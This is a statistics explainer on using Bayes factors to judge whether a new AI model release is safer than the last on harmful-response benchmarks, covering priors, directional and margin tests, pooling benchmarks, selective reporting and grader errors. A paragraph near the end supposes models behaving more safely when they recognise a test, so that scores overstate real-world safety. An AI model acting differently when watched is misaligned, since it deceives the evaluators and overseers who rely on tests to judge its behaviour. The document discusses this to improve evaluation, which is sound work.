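BIC fixes the prior and tests only whether two versions have exactly the same true score. Other conversions use the same published numbers but let the analyst change the prior, test for an improvement, or tolerate a small deterioration. The results can differ widely. In the running example, where harmful responses fell from 32 to 20 on 400 prompts, a popular default test favours no change by 1.9 to 1. A one-sided test with a 3-point prior favours an improvement by 5.3 to 1, and a test of "no more than one point worse" favours the new version by about 175 to 1.

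### The default Cauchy prior

The JZS Bayes factor, which Aust and colleagues used to check JAB, puts a Cauchy prior on the true difference. Harold Jeffreys proposed this prior, and a 2009 paper by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues brought it into common use. The prior has one setting, its scale r, measured in standard deviations of a single score. Half of the prior probability lies within r of zero.

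Van Ravenzwaaij, Monden and colleagues (2019), in *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs*, describe the Cauchy as a bell curve whose own width is uncertain. Suppose its variance is g. The Bayes factor for a paired t test averages the result for each g over all possible values:

BF10 = ∫ (1 + ng)^(−1/2) × [(1 + t²/((1 + ng)(n − 1))) ÷ (1 + t²/(n − 1))]^(−n/2) × p(g) dg

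where p(g) = r/√(2π) × g^(−3/2) × exp(−r²/(2g)). The integral has no simple solution, but software can evaluate it from t and n alone. Morey and Rouder (2023), in *Computation of Bayes Factors for Common Designs*, document a function called ttest.tstat that does this in R. For the running example, the inputs are t = 2.13 and n1 = 400. The function returns the logarithm of BF10 unless the user asks for the simple form, which here is 0.53. BF01 is therefore 1.9.

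With hundreds of prompts, a calculator gives almost the same answer:

BF01 ≈ √(π/2) × (s² + d²)/(s × SE) × exp(−z²/2)

Here d is the observed difference and s is the scale in percentage points. The function's default r is 0.707 and the standard deviation of a change score is 28 points, so s is 0.707 × 28, or about 20. With d = 3, SE = 1.41 and z = 2.13, the formula also gives 1.9.

That is hardly different from BIC's 2.1, because the two priors are similarly wide. The median size of a true change is 20 points under the default Cauchy prior and 19 points under BIC's normal prior. The Cauchy also has heavier tails, so under it the probability of a change of more than 100 points, which is impossible for a percentage, is one in eight. An analyst who replaces BIC with this default gets a more exact calculation but still has an overly wide prior.

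Rouder and colleagues used a wider default, r = 1, in their 2009 paper. Morey and Rouder explain that the software later moved to 0.707 because the old setting put more weight on large effects. With r = 1, BF01 for the running example is 2.6. The user can instead choose a narrower prior by dividing a realistic change in points by the standard deviation. A scale of 3 points gives r = 3/28 = 0.107, and BF01 falls to 0.52, which favours a change by 1.9 to 1. As the scale widens, the result switches from favouring a change to favouring no change at about 10 points.

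One reason to prefer a Cauchy prior to a bell curve in very small samples is that it lets the Bayes factor grow without limit as t increases, as Jeffreys wanted. With a bell curve and an estimated standard deviation, the Bayes factor has an upper limit. For five runs and a bell curve one standard deviation wide, BF10 can't exceed 36, however large t becomes. With 400 prompts, the limit is too high to reach in practice, so the prior's shape matters much less than its width.

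### The Pearson Bayes factor

Faulkenberry's 2020 paper offers a conversion that needs neither an integral nor a large sample. The Pearson Bayes factor takes F and its two degrees of freedom:

PBF10 = [Γ(df1/2 + α + 1) × Γ(df2/2)] ÷ [Γ((df1 + df2)/2) × Γ(α + 1)] × (1 + F × df1/df2)^(df2/2 − α − 1)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and α is a setting between −½ and 0 that controls the shape of the prior. For the small experiment where BIC gave a BF10 of 23, above the Sellke bound of 11, this formula gives 7.3 when α is −½ and 10.4 when α is 0, both below the bound.

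For two versions and α = −½, Faulkenberry (2025), in *Closed-form approximations of the two-sample Pearson Bayes factor*, simplifies the formula to

PBF10 ≈ √[2/(πν) × (1 + t²/ν)^(ν − 1)]

where ν is the degrees of freedom of the t test. The simplification also avoids a computing problem. R's gamma function overflows when ν is above 343, so the original formula fails on a 400-prompt benchmark unless the user works with logarithms. Faulkenberry derived the formula for independent groups, but the algebra is the same for a paired test with ν = 399. In the running example, (1 + 4.54/399)^398 is 90, multiplying by 2/(399π) gives 0.144, and the square root is 0.38. BF01 is therefore 2.6. With α = 0 it is 1.7.

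The Pearson prior applies to a ratio of variances, which makes it hard to picture. The ratio compares how much the true group means vary with how much individual scores vary around them. The name comes from the curve assigned to this ratio, a Pearson Type VI distribution. With hundreds of prompts and α = −½, the implied prior on the difference is almost exactly a Cauchy with r = 1, which is why the result matches the 2.6 above. Setting α to 0 gives a narrower prior with lighter tails. (Faulkenberry's 2020 paper describes the effect of α the other way round, and the 2025 paper corrects this.)

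| Prior on the difference | Half of true changes exceed (points) | BF01, running example |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy, r = 1 | 28 | 2.6 |
| Pearson, α = −½ | 28 | 2.6 |
| Cauchy, r = 0.707 | 20 | 1.9 |
| BIC's bell curve | 19 | 2.1 |
| Pearson, α = 0 | 16 | 1.7 |
| Cauchy, scale of 3 points | 3 | 0.52 |
| Bell curve, τ = 3 points | 2 | 0.37 |

Faulkenberry compared the Pearson, JZS and BIC methods on simulated experiments with three groups, using 1,000 data sets for each setting. The Pearson and BIC methods chose H0 more reliably than JZS when there was no effect, but JZS usually did better when there was one. A wide prior favours H0 in this way whatever formula the analyst uses, so the simulation can't show which method suits a comparison of two releases of a model.

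The Pearson formula, like BIC, can mislead when a test has several degrees of freedom. In the earlier example of 450 prompts in ten categories of harm, the result was borderline significant, yet BIC gave odds of 180 million to 1 that the changes were equal. The Pearson formula gives between 180,000 and 680,000 to 1, depending on α, which is still absurd when a stated 5-point prior gives 2.7 to 1 for unequal changes. Faulkenberry calls the formula "exact" in the sense that it is exact for the Pearson prior, and with ten groups the differences between categories expected under that prior are again something like 90 points.

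### Is there a change, and which way does it go?

A developer who says that a new version is safer is predicting a direction, but the Bayes factors so far give H1 credit for deteriorations too. To test for an improvement, the analyst cuts off the half of the prior that covers deteriorations and doubles the height of the other half, so that it still adds up to 100%. If the original prior is symmetric around zero, no new integral is needed:

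BF for improvement over no change = BF10 × 2 × P(improvement)

where P(improvement) is the posterior probability, assuming H1, that the new version has the lower harmful rate. Before the data it was ½. The formula multiplies BF10 by the factor by which this probability has grown.

The calculation is short with a bell-curve prior because the posterior is also a bell curve. Its centre is w × d and its standard deviation is SE × √w, where w = τ²/(τ² + SE²) is the share of the observed difference left after the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. With τ = 3 points, w is 0.82, the centre is 2.46 points and the standard deviation is 1.27. Zero is 1.93 standard deviations below the centre, so P(improvement) is 0.973. Multiplying the BF10 of 2.7 by 2 × 0.973 gives a Bayes factor of 5.3 for an improvement over no change. The same method gives 0.15 for a deterioration, so the data favour no change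 over a deterioration by about 7 to 1.

A one-sided test can also weaken the case for no change. Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues reanalysed a trial of inhaled adrenaline for infants with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. Infants stayed in hospital for an average of 63.6 hours on adrenaline and 68.1 hours on saline, a difference with a standard error of 5.6 hours and a p value of 0.42. The default two-sided test favours no effect by 6.6 to 1. The doctors wanted to know whether adrenaline shortens the stay, and a one-sided test of that hypothesis favours no effect by only 4.2 to 1, because the average stay was shorter on adrenaline.

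The analyst must choose the direction before seeing the scores. Choosing it afterwards can at most double the Bayes factor. In the running example, it raises the factor from 2.7 to 5.3, which moves the result from "weak" to "positive" on Raftery's scale without any new data. The one-sided comparison also excludes deterioration, so a reader who thinks it is possible should keep three hypotheses. With prior probabilities of 50% for no change and 25% for each direction, the posterior probabilities are 71% for an improvement, 27% for no change and 2% for a deterioration.

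A test of direction leaves out "no change" and compares only the hypotheses that the version got better or worse. With the 3-point prior, the odds are 0.973 to 0.027, or 36 to 1 for an improvement. Aust and colleagues approximate the Bayes factor for the less likely direction as p/(1 − p), where p is the one-sided p-value. A p of 0.017 gives about 58 to 1 for an improvement. This approximation in effect assumes a very wide prior.

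So the same 32 discordant pairs provide weak evidence that anything changed but strong evidence that any change was for the better. The results differ because only the test for any change allows a true difference of exactly zero. Berger (2003) notes that p values and Bayesian answers disagree mainly over precise hypotheses such as "no change" and are often similar for one-sided ones. Prior width also has less influence on the evidence about direction. With BIC's 28-point prior, the evidence still favors an improvement over a deterioration by 58 to 1, even though BF01 moves to the other side of 1.

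A report that gives the larger number should therefore state which test produced it. The statement "58 to 1 that the new version is safer" assumes that the harmful rate changed, even though it sounds like proof of an improvement.

### No worse by more than a set margin

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "on par with or better than" its predecessor. An exact-zero H0 fits this claim poorly because an improvement would count as evidence against the developer's claim. An exact-zero H0 also doesn't specify how large a deterioration still counts as "on par".

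Medical researchers test claims like this with non-inferiority trials. They fix a margin in advance and ask whether the new treatment is worse than the old one by more than that. Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues cite a review of 88 medical studies from 1992 to 1996 that claimed two treatments were equivalent. Of these studies, 67% wrongly based the claim on a non-significant test for a difference, and only 23% had set a margin beforehand.

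The Bayesian version compares the odds on the claim before and after the data:

BF = posterior odds of "no worse than the margin" ÷ prior odds of the same claim

With a margin of one point and the 3-point prior, the chance before the data that the new version is at most one point worse is 63%, or odds of 1.7 to 1. After the data, the posterior is centred on an improvement of 2.46 points, and a one-point deterioration is 2.7 standard deviations away, so the chance rises to 99.7%, or odds of about 300 to 1. Dividing 300 by 1.7 gives a Bayes factor of about 175.

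The next table repeats this for other results on 400 prompts, with the same scatter in the change scores.

| Harmful responses, new version against old | BIC's BF01 for no change | BF for "at most 1 point worse" |
|---|---|---|
| 12 fewer | 2.1 | 175 |
| Same number | 20 | 2.1 |
| 4 more | 16 | 0.73 |
| 12 more | 2.1 | 0.08 |

BIC ignores direction, so it gives the same Bayes factor for the first and last rows. If the new version failed on 12 more prompts, BIC would still favour "no change" by 2.1 to 1, while the margin test would favour a deterioration of more than a point by 12 to 1. Results like the middle rows are more common, and for those, 400 prompts are too few to rule out such a deterioration.

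A wider margin makes the claim easier to support. For identical scores, the Bayes factor is 2.1 with a one-point margin, 5.5 with two points and 20 with three. Pawel and colleagues therefore want researchers to fix the margin before the study. They also checked how much the margin mattered for their 15 cancer-biology effects. With a margin of 0.74 standard deviations, which one textbook calls liberal, conventional tests established equivalence in both the original study and the repeat for only 4 of the 15. Matching the project's own count of 11 successes would have required margins of more than two standard deviations.

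Margins in standard deviations are especially unsuitable for safety benchmarks. In the running example, 0.74 standard deviations is 21 percentage points. A developer should state the margin in percentage points or as a proportion of the old harmful rate, and explain why users could accept a deterioration of that size.

Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues criticize conventional equivalence tests for requiring a margin, because researchers may have no good grounds for choosing its width, and a Bayes factor can test an exact zero without one. This criticism is fair in basic research, where the question may be whether an effect exists at all. But the meaning of a promise of "no regression" depends on how much deterioration the developer will accept. Losses can also accumulate if the margin is applied only between successive releases. Five versions in a row could each pass with a drop of just under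 one point and leave the model almost five points worse, so the comparison should sometimes use an older version.

An analyst can also allow a tolerance on both sides and test whether the true change is within one point of zero. In the running example, this gives a Bayes factor of 0.40, close to the 0.37 for an exact zero. On a big benchmark, the two tests can give different results. If the harmful rate falls by 0.8 points on 10,000 prompts, with the same scatter as before, the exact-zero test favours a change by 5 to 1, and the tolerance test favours "within one point" by 9 to 1. Both are right, because the change is probably real and probably small. *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) gives a rule of thumb that an exact zero can approximate a small range if the range extends less than a quarter of a standard error on either side.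 A quarter of a standard error is 0.35 points with 400 prompts and 0.07 with 10,000.

Software can do these calculations with other priors. The R package and web application *baymedr* covers tests for superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority. The ttest.tstat function also accepts a range of differences, but in standard deviations, so a user would enter one point as 0.036. The function compares the range with an exact zero. To compare the range with everything outside it, the user runs the function again with its complement option and divides one Bayes factor by the other.

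### A ceiling for readers who have only a p value

A reader who knows neither the standard error nor the number of prompts can't choose a prior in percentage points, but can still use the p value to calculate an upper limit on the evidence for a change. The Sellke bound, used earlier as a check on BIC, caps BF10 at 1/(−e × p × ln p) when p is below 1/e, or about 0.37. The cap is 3.2 for the running example and 2.46 at p = 0.05. With even prior odds, a p value of 0.05 therefore leaves at least a 29% chance that nothing changed.

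The derivation treats the p value as the data. If H0 is true, every p value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the height of its distribution is 1 everywhere. If H1 is true, small p values should be more common. Sellke and colleagues represent this by the curve ξ × p^(ξ − 1), where ξ (xi) lies between 0 and 1 and smaller values of ξ put more probability near zero. The ξ that makes the observed p most likely is −1/ln p. Substituting this value into the curve gives the bound. Sellke and colleagues also show that the same bound holds for a much larger family of curves, as long as the p values under H1 concentrate near zero in a regular way.

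To see what this means for priors on the difference, they calculated the largest possible BF10 for normally distributed data within each of several classes of prior.

| Priors allowed under H1 | Largest BF10 at p = 0.05 | Largest BF10 at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curves centred on zero | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| Symmetric, with a single peak at zero | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| The formula | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Any prior symmetric around zero | 3.4 | 13.7 |

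The formula is almost the same as the limit for symmetric priors with a single peak at zero, a class that includes the bell curves and Cauchy curves above. A prior with two peaks, one at improvements of about 3 points and one at deteriorations of the same size, is not in that class and would give the running example a BF10 of 4.8.

The one-sided Bayes factor of 5.3 exceeds the bound of 3.2 for a similar reason. Its prior isn't symmetric, because it puts all its weight on improvements, while the p value of 0.034 counts surprising results in both directions. Entering the one-sided p value of 0.017 in the formula raises the bound to about 5.3, in line with the one-sided Bayes factor. Checking a Bayes factor against the bound therefore requires a p value for the same hypothesis, whether one-sided or two-sided.

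The bound cannot support a claim of "no change". For any p above 0.37, the ceiling on BF10 is 1, whether the benchmark had 50 prompts or 50,000. The bound uses the prior most favourable to H1 within its class, and Sellke and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it against H0. They recommend it mainly when the analyst has no particular alternative in mind, and a full Bayes factor otherwise.

### Setting the scale from earlier releases

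An earlier study of the same question can guide what size of effect to expect. *How Bayes factors change scientific practice* (Dienes, 2016) uses half of a bell curve as the prior, covering only effects in the predicted direction, with a standard deviation equal to the effect in the original study. In one example, an experiment on word perception found that one condition caused 4.8 percentage points more errors than another. A repeat with well over a 95% chance of detecting the original effect found a difference of only 1.4 points, with a standard error of 1.1 and p = 0.24. With a scale of 4.8 points, the Bayes factor for the effect is 0.79, so the repeat hardly counts against the original finding, despite its high power and non-significant result.

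A developer has better material than one earlier study, because it has usually run the same benchmark on several past releases. Observed changes overstate the true ones, since each contains sampling noise as well. Subtracting the noise gives a simple estimate:

τ² ≈ average squared change − average squared standard error

Suppose the last five releases improved a score by 4, −2, 3, −1 and 5 points, each with a standard error of 1.4. The squared changes average 11, the squared standard error is about 2, and the remaining 9 gives τ = 3 points. (These changes are invented, and published system cards rarely contain enough to do the same for a real model.)

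Five releases give only a rough estimate of τ. If true changes are normally distributed, a 95% interval for τ runs from about 1.5 to 8 points. That is precise enough for the running example, because across the interval BF10 stays between 1.6 and 2.8 and the one-sided Bayes factor stays between 3.1 and 5.3. The important step is ruling out a scale of 20 or 30 points, which a short release history can do.

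The past results have to be comparable, however, because a change of grader or prompts between releases makes τ too large. Selection can make τ too small. Developers may hold back versions that do badly on safety tests, so the published changes can be smaller, and more often improvements, than those across all the versions they trained. An internal record that includes the rejected versions would be a better basis for the prior.

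### The objection that a chosen prior invites tuning

A developer free to choose τ could pick whichever value gives the answer it wants. Dienes calls this kind of practice "B-hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, where researchers adjust an analysis until p drops below 0.05. This risk is the best argument for a fixed default such as BIC or the standard Cauchy, which nobody can adjust to suit one result.

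The choice of prior can inflate the evidence for no change far more than the evidence for a change, though. In the running example, a normal prior centred on zero never gives a BF10 above 2.8, but BF01 grows without limit as the prior widens, which Faulkenberry's 2020 paper discusses as Bartlett's paradox. Tuning the prior is therefore mainly a danger when a company wants to show that safety hasn't changed.

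Publishing the prior scale, τ, removes most of the danger. In the running example, a BF01 of 10 would require a τ of about 136 points, which no reader would accept if it were printed beside the result. Anyone who disagrees with the chosen scale can recalculate the Bayes factor from the difference and its standard error in a minute or two.

Stating τ, the direction and any margin before running the benchmark is better still. A developer could do this once, in its testing policy, and keep the same τ for several releases. That would prevent it from using a wide prior where it hopes to show no change and a narrow one where it hopes to show an improvement.

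When people reasonably disagree about the prior's scale, τ, the developer can report Bayes factors for a range of scales. In the running example, the developer could state τ = 3 points and also report the results for half and twice that. BF10 is 2.3 at 1.5 points, 2.7 at 3 and 2.0 at 6, so the evidence for a change is weak at all three. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) discusses an extension of this idea, in which statisticians report the Bayes factor as a continuous function of the prior's setting. The range should extend at least to the largest change that someone familiar with the model would call plausible. The developer should also give the scale at which BF10 falls below 1 and the result starts to favor no change, which is 13 points here with a bell-curve prior.

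## Reporting the evidence from one or several benchmarks

A good report gives the size of the change before the Bayes factor and includes enough detail for readers to redo the calculation with another prior. The table does this for the running example, where the 400 prompts are ten phrasings of each of 40 harmful requests.

| What to report | Running example |
|---|---|
| Difference and 95% interval | Harmful rate down from 8% to 5%, or 3.0 points (0.2 to 5.8) |
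| Test and unit of analysis | Paired t test on prompts, t = 2.13 (22 fixed, 10 newly failed) |
| Sample size | 400 prompts from 40 requests |
| Prior on the difference | Bell curve centred on zero, standard deviation 3 points |
| Bayes factor | 2.7 for a change over no change; 5.3 for an improvement over no change |
| Other priors | BF10 of 2.0 to 2.7 for standard deviations of 1.5 to 6 points; below 1 beyond 13 points |
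| Allowance for related prompts | BF10 of 0.9 to 1.3 with the same priors, if ρ is 0.1 (effective sample size 211) |

As with the prior, the developer should choose the test and the unit before running the benchmark. With the raw data, it can also measure how closely related prompts move together and put the corrected interval and Bayes factor first. A reader who has to guess ρ can support a statement like this:

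> Harmful responses fell from 8% to 5% of 400 prompts (difference 3.0 points, 95% interval 0.2 to 5.8, treating prompts as independent). If versions typically differ by about 3 points, this is weak evidence of a change (BF10 = 2.7). Using other plausible priors and allowing for related prompts gives Bayes factors from 0.9 to 2.7, so we can't tell from this benchmark whether the new version is safer.

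Compare a statement based on the BIC figure alone:

> A Bayesian analysis of 400 prompts favoured no change in safety (BF01 = 2.1).

The arithmetic is correct, but a reader can't tell that the result depends on expecting changes of around 28 points, or that 12 more harmful responses would give the same result as 12 fewer.

### Combining benchmarks

Multiplying the Bayes factors from two benchmarks is a tempting way to combine them. Wagenmakers did this in an introduction to the BIC conversion, where two similar experiments gave BF01s of 14.9 and 2.5. Their product, 37.25, counts as strong evidence for no effect.

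Multiplying the Bayes factors from two data sets is valid if the data sets are independent and the first result wouldn't change what H1 predicts for the second. The second condition holds if H1 specifies an exact difference, such as 3 points, because the size is then already fixed. It also holds if the two true differences are unrelated, as they might be for a test of biased answers and a test of help with hacking.

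Even then, the product compares only two possibilities, that neither score truly changed and that both did. Suppose the Bayes factors of 14.9 and 2.5 came from two unrelated benchmarks, each with even prior odds. The probability that neither score truly changed is 67%, and the probability that both did is 1.8%, which gives the ratio of 37. This ratio leaves out the 31% probability that exactly one of them changed.

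More often, the benchmarks measure related things, and a developer wants to know about one underlying change. The first result then tells us something about the size of that change, so the prior needs updating before the second calculation. Wagenmakers, Verhagen and Ly (2015), in *How to quantify the evidence for the absence of a correlation*, give the rule:

BF(both data sets) = BF(first) × BF(second, given the first)

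Multiplying Bayes factors from separate studies can give a very different result from analysing their data together. In the first four of nine attempts to replicate a finding that lonely people take warmer baths, the BF01s were 7.90, 17.36, 2.09 and 4.21. Their product is about 1,207, but analysing the four data sets together gives only 16. Multiplying uses the original wide prior for every study, so it penalises H1 each time for predicting large correlations, even though the first study had already made them implausible.

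Plain multiplication can also understate an effect. Ly, Etz and colleagues (2018), in *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*, reanalysed two experiments on whether great apes anticipate the actions of someone with a false belief. In the first, 20 of 30 apes looked first at the predicted place, for a BF10 of 1.15. In the second, 17 of 22 did. With the updated prior, the second experiment has a BF10 of 16.4, and the product is 19.0, the same as for all 52 looks together. Without updating, the second BF10 would be 6.9 and the product only 8.0. (The formula is the one for discordant pairs, so 20 fixes and 10 new failures followed by 17 and 5 would give the same numbers.)

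A reader can do the updating from published summaries. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* gives a formula that uses the first estimate and its standard error as H1's prior for the second data set. That 2022 paper writes it in terms equivalent to

BF01(second, given the first) = √(1 + SE₁²/SE₂²) × exp(−½ × [d₂²/SE₂² − (d₂ − d₁)²/(SE₁² + SE₂²)])

where d₁ and d₂ are the observed differences. Suppose a second benchmark of 400 prompts exactly repeats the running example's result. The formula gives a BF10 of 6.8 for the second benchmark. Multiplying by the first benchmark's 2.7 gives about 19.

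It is usually simpler to average the differences, weighting each by 1/SE², and then calculate one Bayes factor. The standard error of the average is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the weights. Here the average is 3.0 points with a standard error of 1.00, and the 3-point prior again gives a BF10 of 19. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) takes the same approach to a set of language experiments, saving only the estimate and standard error from each. Results varied widely between the data sets, but the combined BF10 was above 100.

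With BIC, multiplying the Bayes factors from separate benchmarks and pooling their prompts can lead to opposite conclusions. Each of the two benchmarks gives a BF01 of 2.1, so multiplying favours no change by 4.3 to 1, whereas pooling the 800 prompts favours a change by 3.3 to 1. Multiplying also lets a developer inflate the evidence for no change by splitting up a test. If two versions have identical scores on 400 prompts, BIC gives a BF01 of 20. If the developer divides the prompts into four categories of 100, and the scores are identical in each, the product is 10,000.

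Pooling assumes that the benchmarks have independent errors and the same true change, and these assumptions are easy to violate. The next table shows the BF10 for the same two benchmarks, with the 3-point prior, when either assumption fails.

| Situation | Standard error of the average (points) | BF10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts, same true change | 1.00 | 19 |
| Half of each benchmark's prompts also appear in the other | 1.22 | 5.1 |
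| True changes vary between benchmarks (standard deviation 2 points) | 1.73 | 1.5 |
| A shared grader error shifts both results (standard deviation 2 points) | 2.23 | 1.1 |

The overlapping prompts count only once, so there are 600 distinct prompts instead of 800. The ape experiments have a similar weakness, since 29 of the 30 apes in the second experiment had also taken part in the first.

In the third row, H0 is that the average change over all benchmarks of this kind is zero. Two benchmarks are then a small sample, however many prompts each contains. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) found that variation between people mattered in an experiment where 48 people tossed coins. Some people's coins landed on the side they started on more often than others'. Once the analysis allowed for this, the best-supported average rate of landing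 on the starting side was 51%. This agreed with a physical theory of coin tossing, while the result of the simpler analysis had not.

The shared grader is the most serious problem. If it is biased toward the new version's writing style, both benchmark scores improve together, and adding a third benchmark with the same grader wouldn't average out the error.

### Choosing which results to publish

All these calculations assume that the developer reports every benchmark it ran. Suppose a new version is really 3 points worse than the old one, and the developer compares them on ten independent benchmarks like the one in the running example. BIC would give a BF01 above 3 on about four of them. If the developer published only those four, every benchmark in its report would show "positive" evidence of no change.

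A better prior doesn't solve the problem. With the 3-point prior, a developer who runs 20 such benchmarks when nothing has changed still has a 44% chance of getting at least one BF10 above 3. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* says that Bayes factors "cannot work miracles" and that their value depends on how representative the data are.

If the developer publishes all 20 results, readers can allow for the number of tests through the prior odds. Even prior odds of a change on each benchmark imply, if the benchmarks are independent, a chance of about one in a million that nothing changed on any of them. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that nothing changed would instead start at about 28 to 1 against a change on each benchmark. A BF10 of 2.7 then gives only a 9% probability of a change on that benchmark, compared with 73% from even odds. The developer therefore doesn't need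 to adjust the Bayes factors for the number of tests, although it would need to adjust p values.

Statisticians have methods for estimating what is missing from a selective record. *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis* applies such a method to nine experiments in which the psychologist Daryl Bem claimed to show that people can sense future events. The method averages over several models of how results are selected for publication. The three or four benchmarks in a system card provide very little data for such models, and a complete list of the tests would be far more useful.

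### Stopping a test early

Optional stopping means using the results so far to decide whether to continue testing. It invalidates an ordinary p value, because a developer who keeps testing will eventually get below 0.05 even if nothing changed. Wagenmakers and colleagues consider the freedom to stop at any time an advantage of Bayes factors. A stopping rule based only on results already seen affects the probability of the data equally under H0 and H1, so it cancels out of the Bayes factor.

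The chance that stopping misleads is also limited. If H0 is true and the developer fixed the prior beforehand, the chance that BF10 ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, however often the developer checks.

Optional stopping can still distort the other numbers in the report. The usual 95% interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance, and stopping a test when the evidence for a change looks strong tends to exaggerate the difference. The prompts also need to be in random order, or the developer may stop before reaching the hard ones. Discarding an unfavourable run and starting again is selection rather than optional stopping.

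A wide prior makes it particularly easy to stop testing and conclude "no change". If the models' scores are identical, the BIC approximation gives a BF01 of 3 after nine prompts. Reaching the same value with the 3-point prior and the running example's scatter takes about 700 prompts.

Looking at results early can also save money. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the results so far to choose which prompt to run next. On two benchmarks for AI agents, this took 43–44% fewer runs on average than spreading runs evenly across prompts. It helped little on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, because the model responded to nearly all of them the same way.

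### Errors that more prompts won't fix

A Bayes factor compares explanations of the recorded scores, so it will still show strong evidence of a change if the scores changed for a reason unrelated to the model's safety.

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports experiments in which five 2026 models answered questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. In the standard multiple-choice format, 83.0% of their answers were safe, compared with 99.2% when the same questions were open-ended. The same change of format lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 9.2 points and barely changed them on a test of facts about AI, which makes more lenient marking a less likely explanation for the increase on BBQ.

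Suppose a developer tested the old version of its model with multiple-choice questions and the new version with open-ended ones, and got those two percentages on 400 prompts. Even with the 3-point prior, the unpaired calculation would favour a change by more than 30 billion to 1, although the model might not have changed at all. The write-up also describes a bug in the code for reading multiple-choice answers that produced a 48-point gap on one benchmark, though the scores looked normal at first.

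Graders cause subtler errors. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that automated graders tend to favour models from their own family, and can prefer longer answers or a particular style. If such a preference affects the two versions differently, it creates a false difference between their scores. Even error rates that are the same for both versions shrink true differences. A grader that misses 20% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones shrinks every true difference by 22%, so a real 3-point deterioration looks like 2.3 points. UK AISI separates the grader's effect from that of the model being graded by fitting a statistical model with a term for each. This needs responses marked by more than one grader, ideally including people.

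Contamination occurs when benchmark prompts, or close copies, end up in a model's training data. The new version may then refuse those prompts without having become safer on others. Testing more prompts from the same benchmark would add apparent support for the wrong conclusion, whereas testing newly written ones might reveal the error.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose both versions respond harmfully to 8% of prompts when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. If the old version never recognises the test and the new one recognises it on three prompts out of eight, their harmful rates will be 8% and 5%, as in the running example, but users would see no improvement. The Bayes factor can't distinguish recognising the test from safer behaviour, so a developer needs other evidence, such as records of real use or tests that are harder to recognise.

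### Estimates and hierarchical models

Some statisticians would skip the Bayes factor and report how large the change is likely to be. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) takes this view and recommends estimates with intervals. It stays mostly within conventional statistics, although one of the intervals it recommends is Bayesian. It treats the choice between conventional and Bayesian statistics as less important than ending the common practices of reporting no uncertainty and running statistics on uncorrected grader scores.

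For one benchmark, an estimate of the change is often more useful in practice than a Bayes factor. In the running example, with the 3-point prior and assuming that the rate did change, there is an 87% probability that the improvement is larger than one point. A Bayes factor is still needed if "no change" is plausible enough to deserve its own probability.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) advises against naming a winner when two models' intervals overlap. This rule is too strict for versions tested on the same prompts. In the running example, the separate intervals overlap (roughly 5–11% and 3–7%), but the paired data favour an improvement over a deterioration by 36 to 1. The paper also suggests using an older version's results as the prior for a newer one. This can help when ranking models, but it is a poor way to test whether the score changed because it pulls the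 new score towards the old one.

Developers who have the response to every prompt can fit a hierarchical model. It estimates a change for each category or benchmark, assuming that these changes scatter around a common average, and estimates the amount of scatter from the data. The model pulls the estimates for noisy categories towards the average, so developers don't have to treat all categories as either identical or unrelated. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) uses such a model to compare two classifiers over many data sets. The model gives the probability that their accuracies are practically equivalent, which is close to what a claim of "comparable" safety means.

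UK AISI's *HiBayES* is a software package that applies hierarchical models to AI evaluations. UK AISI argues that t tests on averaged scores ignore the structure of the data and can overstate or understate a model's abilities, especially when tasks are few and expensive. When UK AISI compared two models across several subject areas, HiBayES gave differences similar to those from t tests but described the uncertainty in more detail. It was more clearly useful on a benchmark where models always solved some tasks and never solved others.

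Item-level data can also reveal a weak spot that an average hides. Kher and colleagues estimate a separate refusal probability for each prompt from repeated responses and a prior, such as the uniform. If a model refuses a prompt ten times out of ten, the uniform prior gives only a 43% probability that its true refusal rate is above 95%. Raising that probability to 95% would take 58 refusals in a row. For a user who sends one dangerous request many times, that prompt's refusal rate matters more than the average over 100 prompts.

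In practice, though, most readers of a system card don't have this data. They have two percentages and perhaps an interval, and a Bayes factor with a stated prior is one of the few things they can calculate from these.

Even a breakdown by category would help considerably. In OSGuard's comparison of guardrails, the overall accuracy of GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed by only 3.1 points, and BIC favoured equal accuracy by 11 to 1. But Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also report accuracy for each source of the proposed actions.

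| Source of the actions | Items | GPT 5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 49 | 87.8% | 73.5% | +14 |
| Interrupted tasks, plausible new action | 112 | 45.5% | 66.1% | −21 |
| Interrupted tasks, deliberately unsafe action | 105 | 74.3% | 57.1% | +17 |
| Tasks with added hazards | 58 | 56.9% | 43.1% | +14 |

GPT 5.1 did better on three of the four sources and much worse on the other, so the two guardrails have similar averages. A test of whether the difference between them is the same for all four sources gives a chi-squared of about 21 with three degrees of freedom (p < 0.001), using the published intervals and treating the models' errors as independent. The guardrails are therefore not interchangeable.

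A developer may have good reasons to keep its harmful prompts secret. It could still publish the number of prompts fixed and newly failed in each category. Outsiders could then fit a simple hierarchical model without seeing the prompts.
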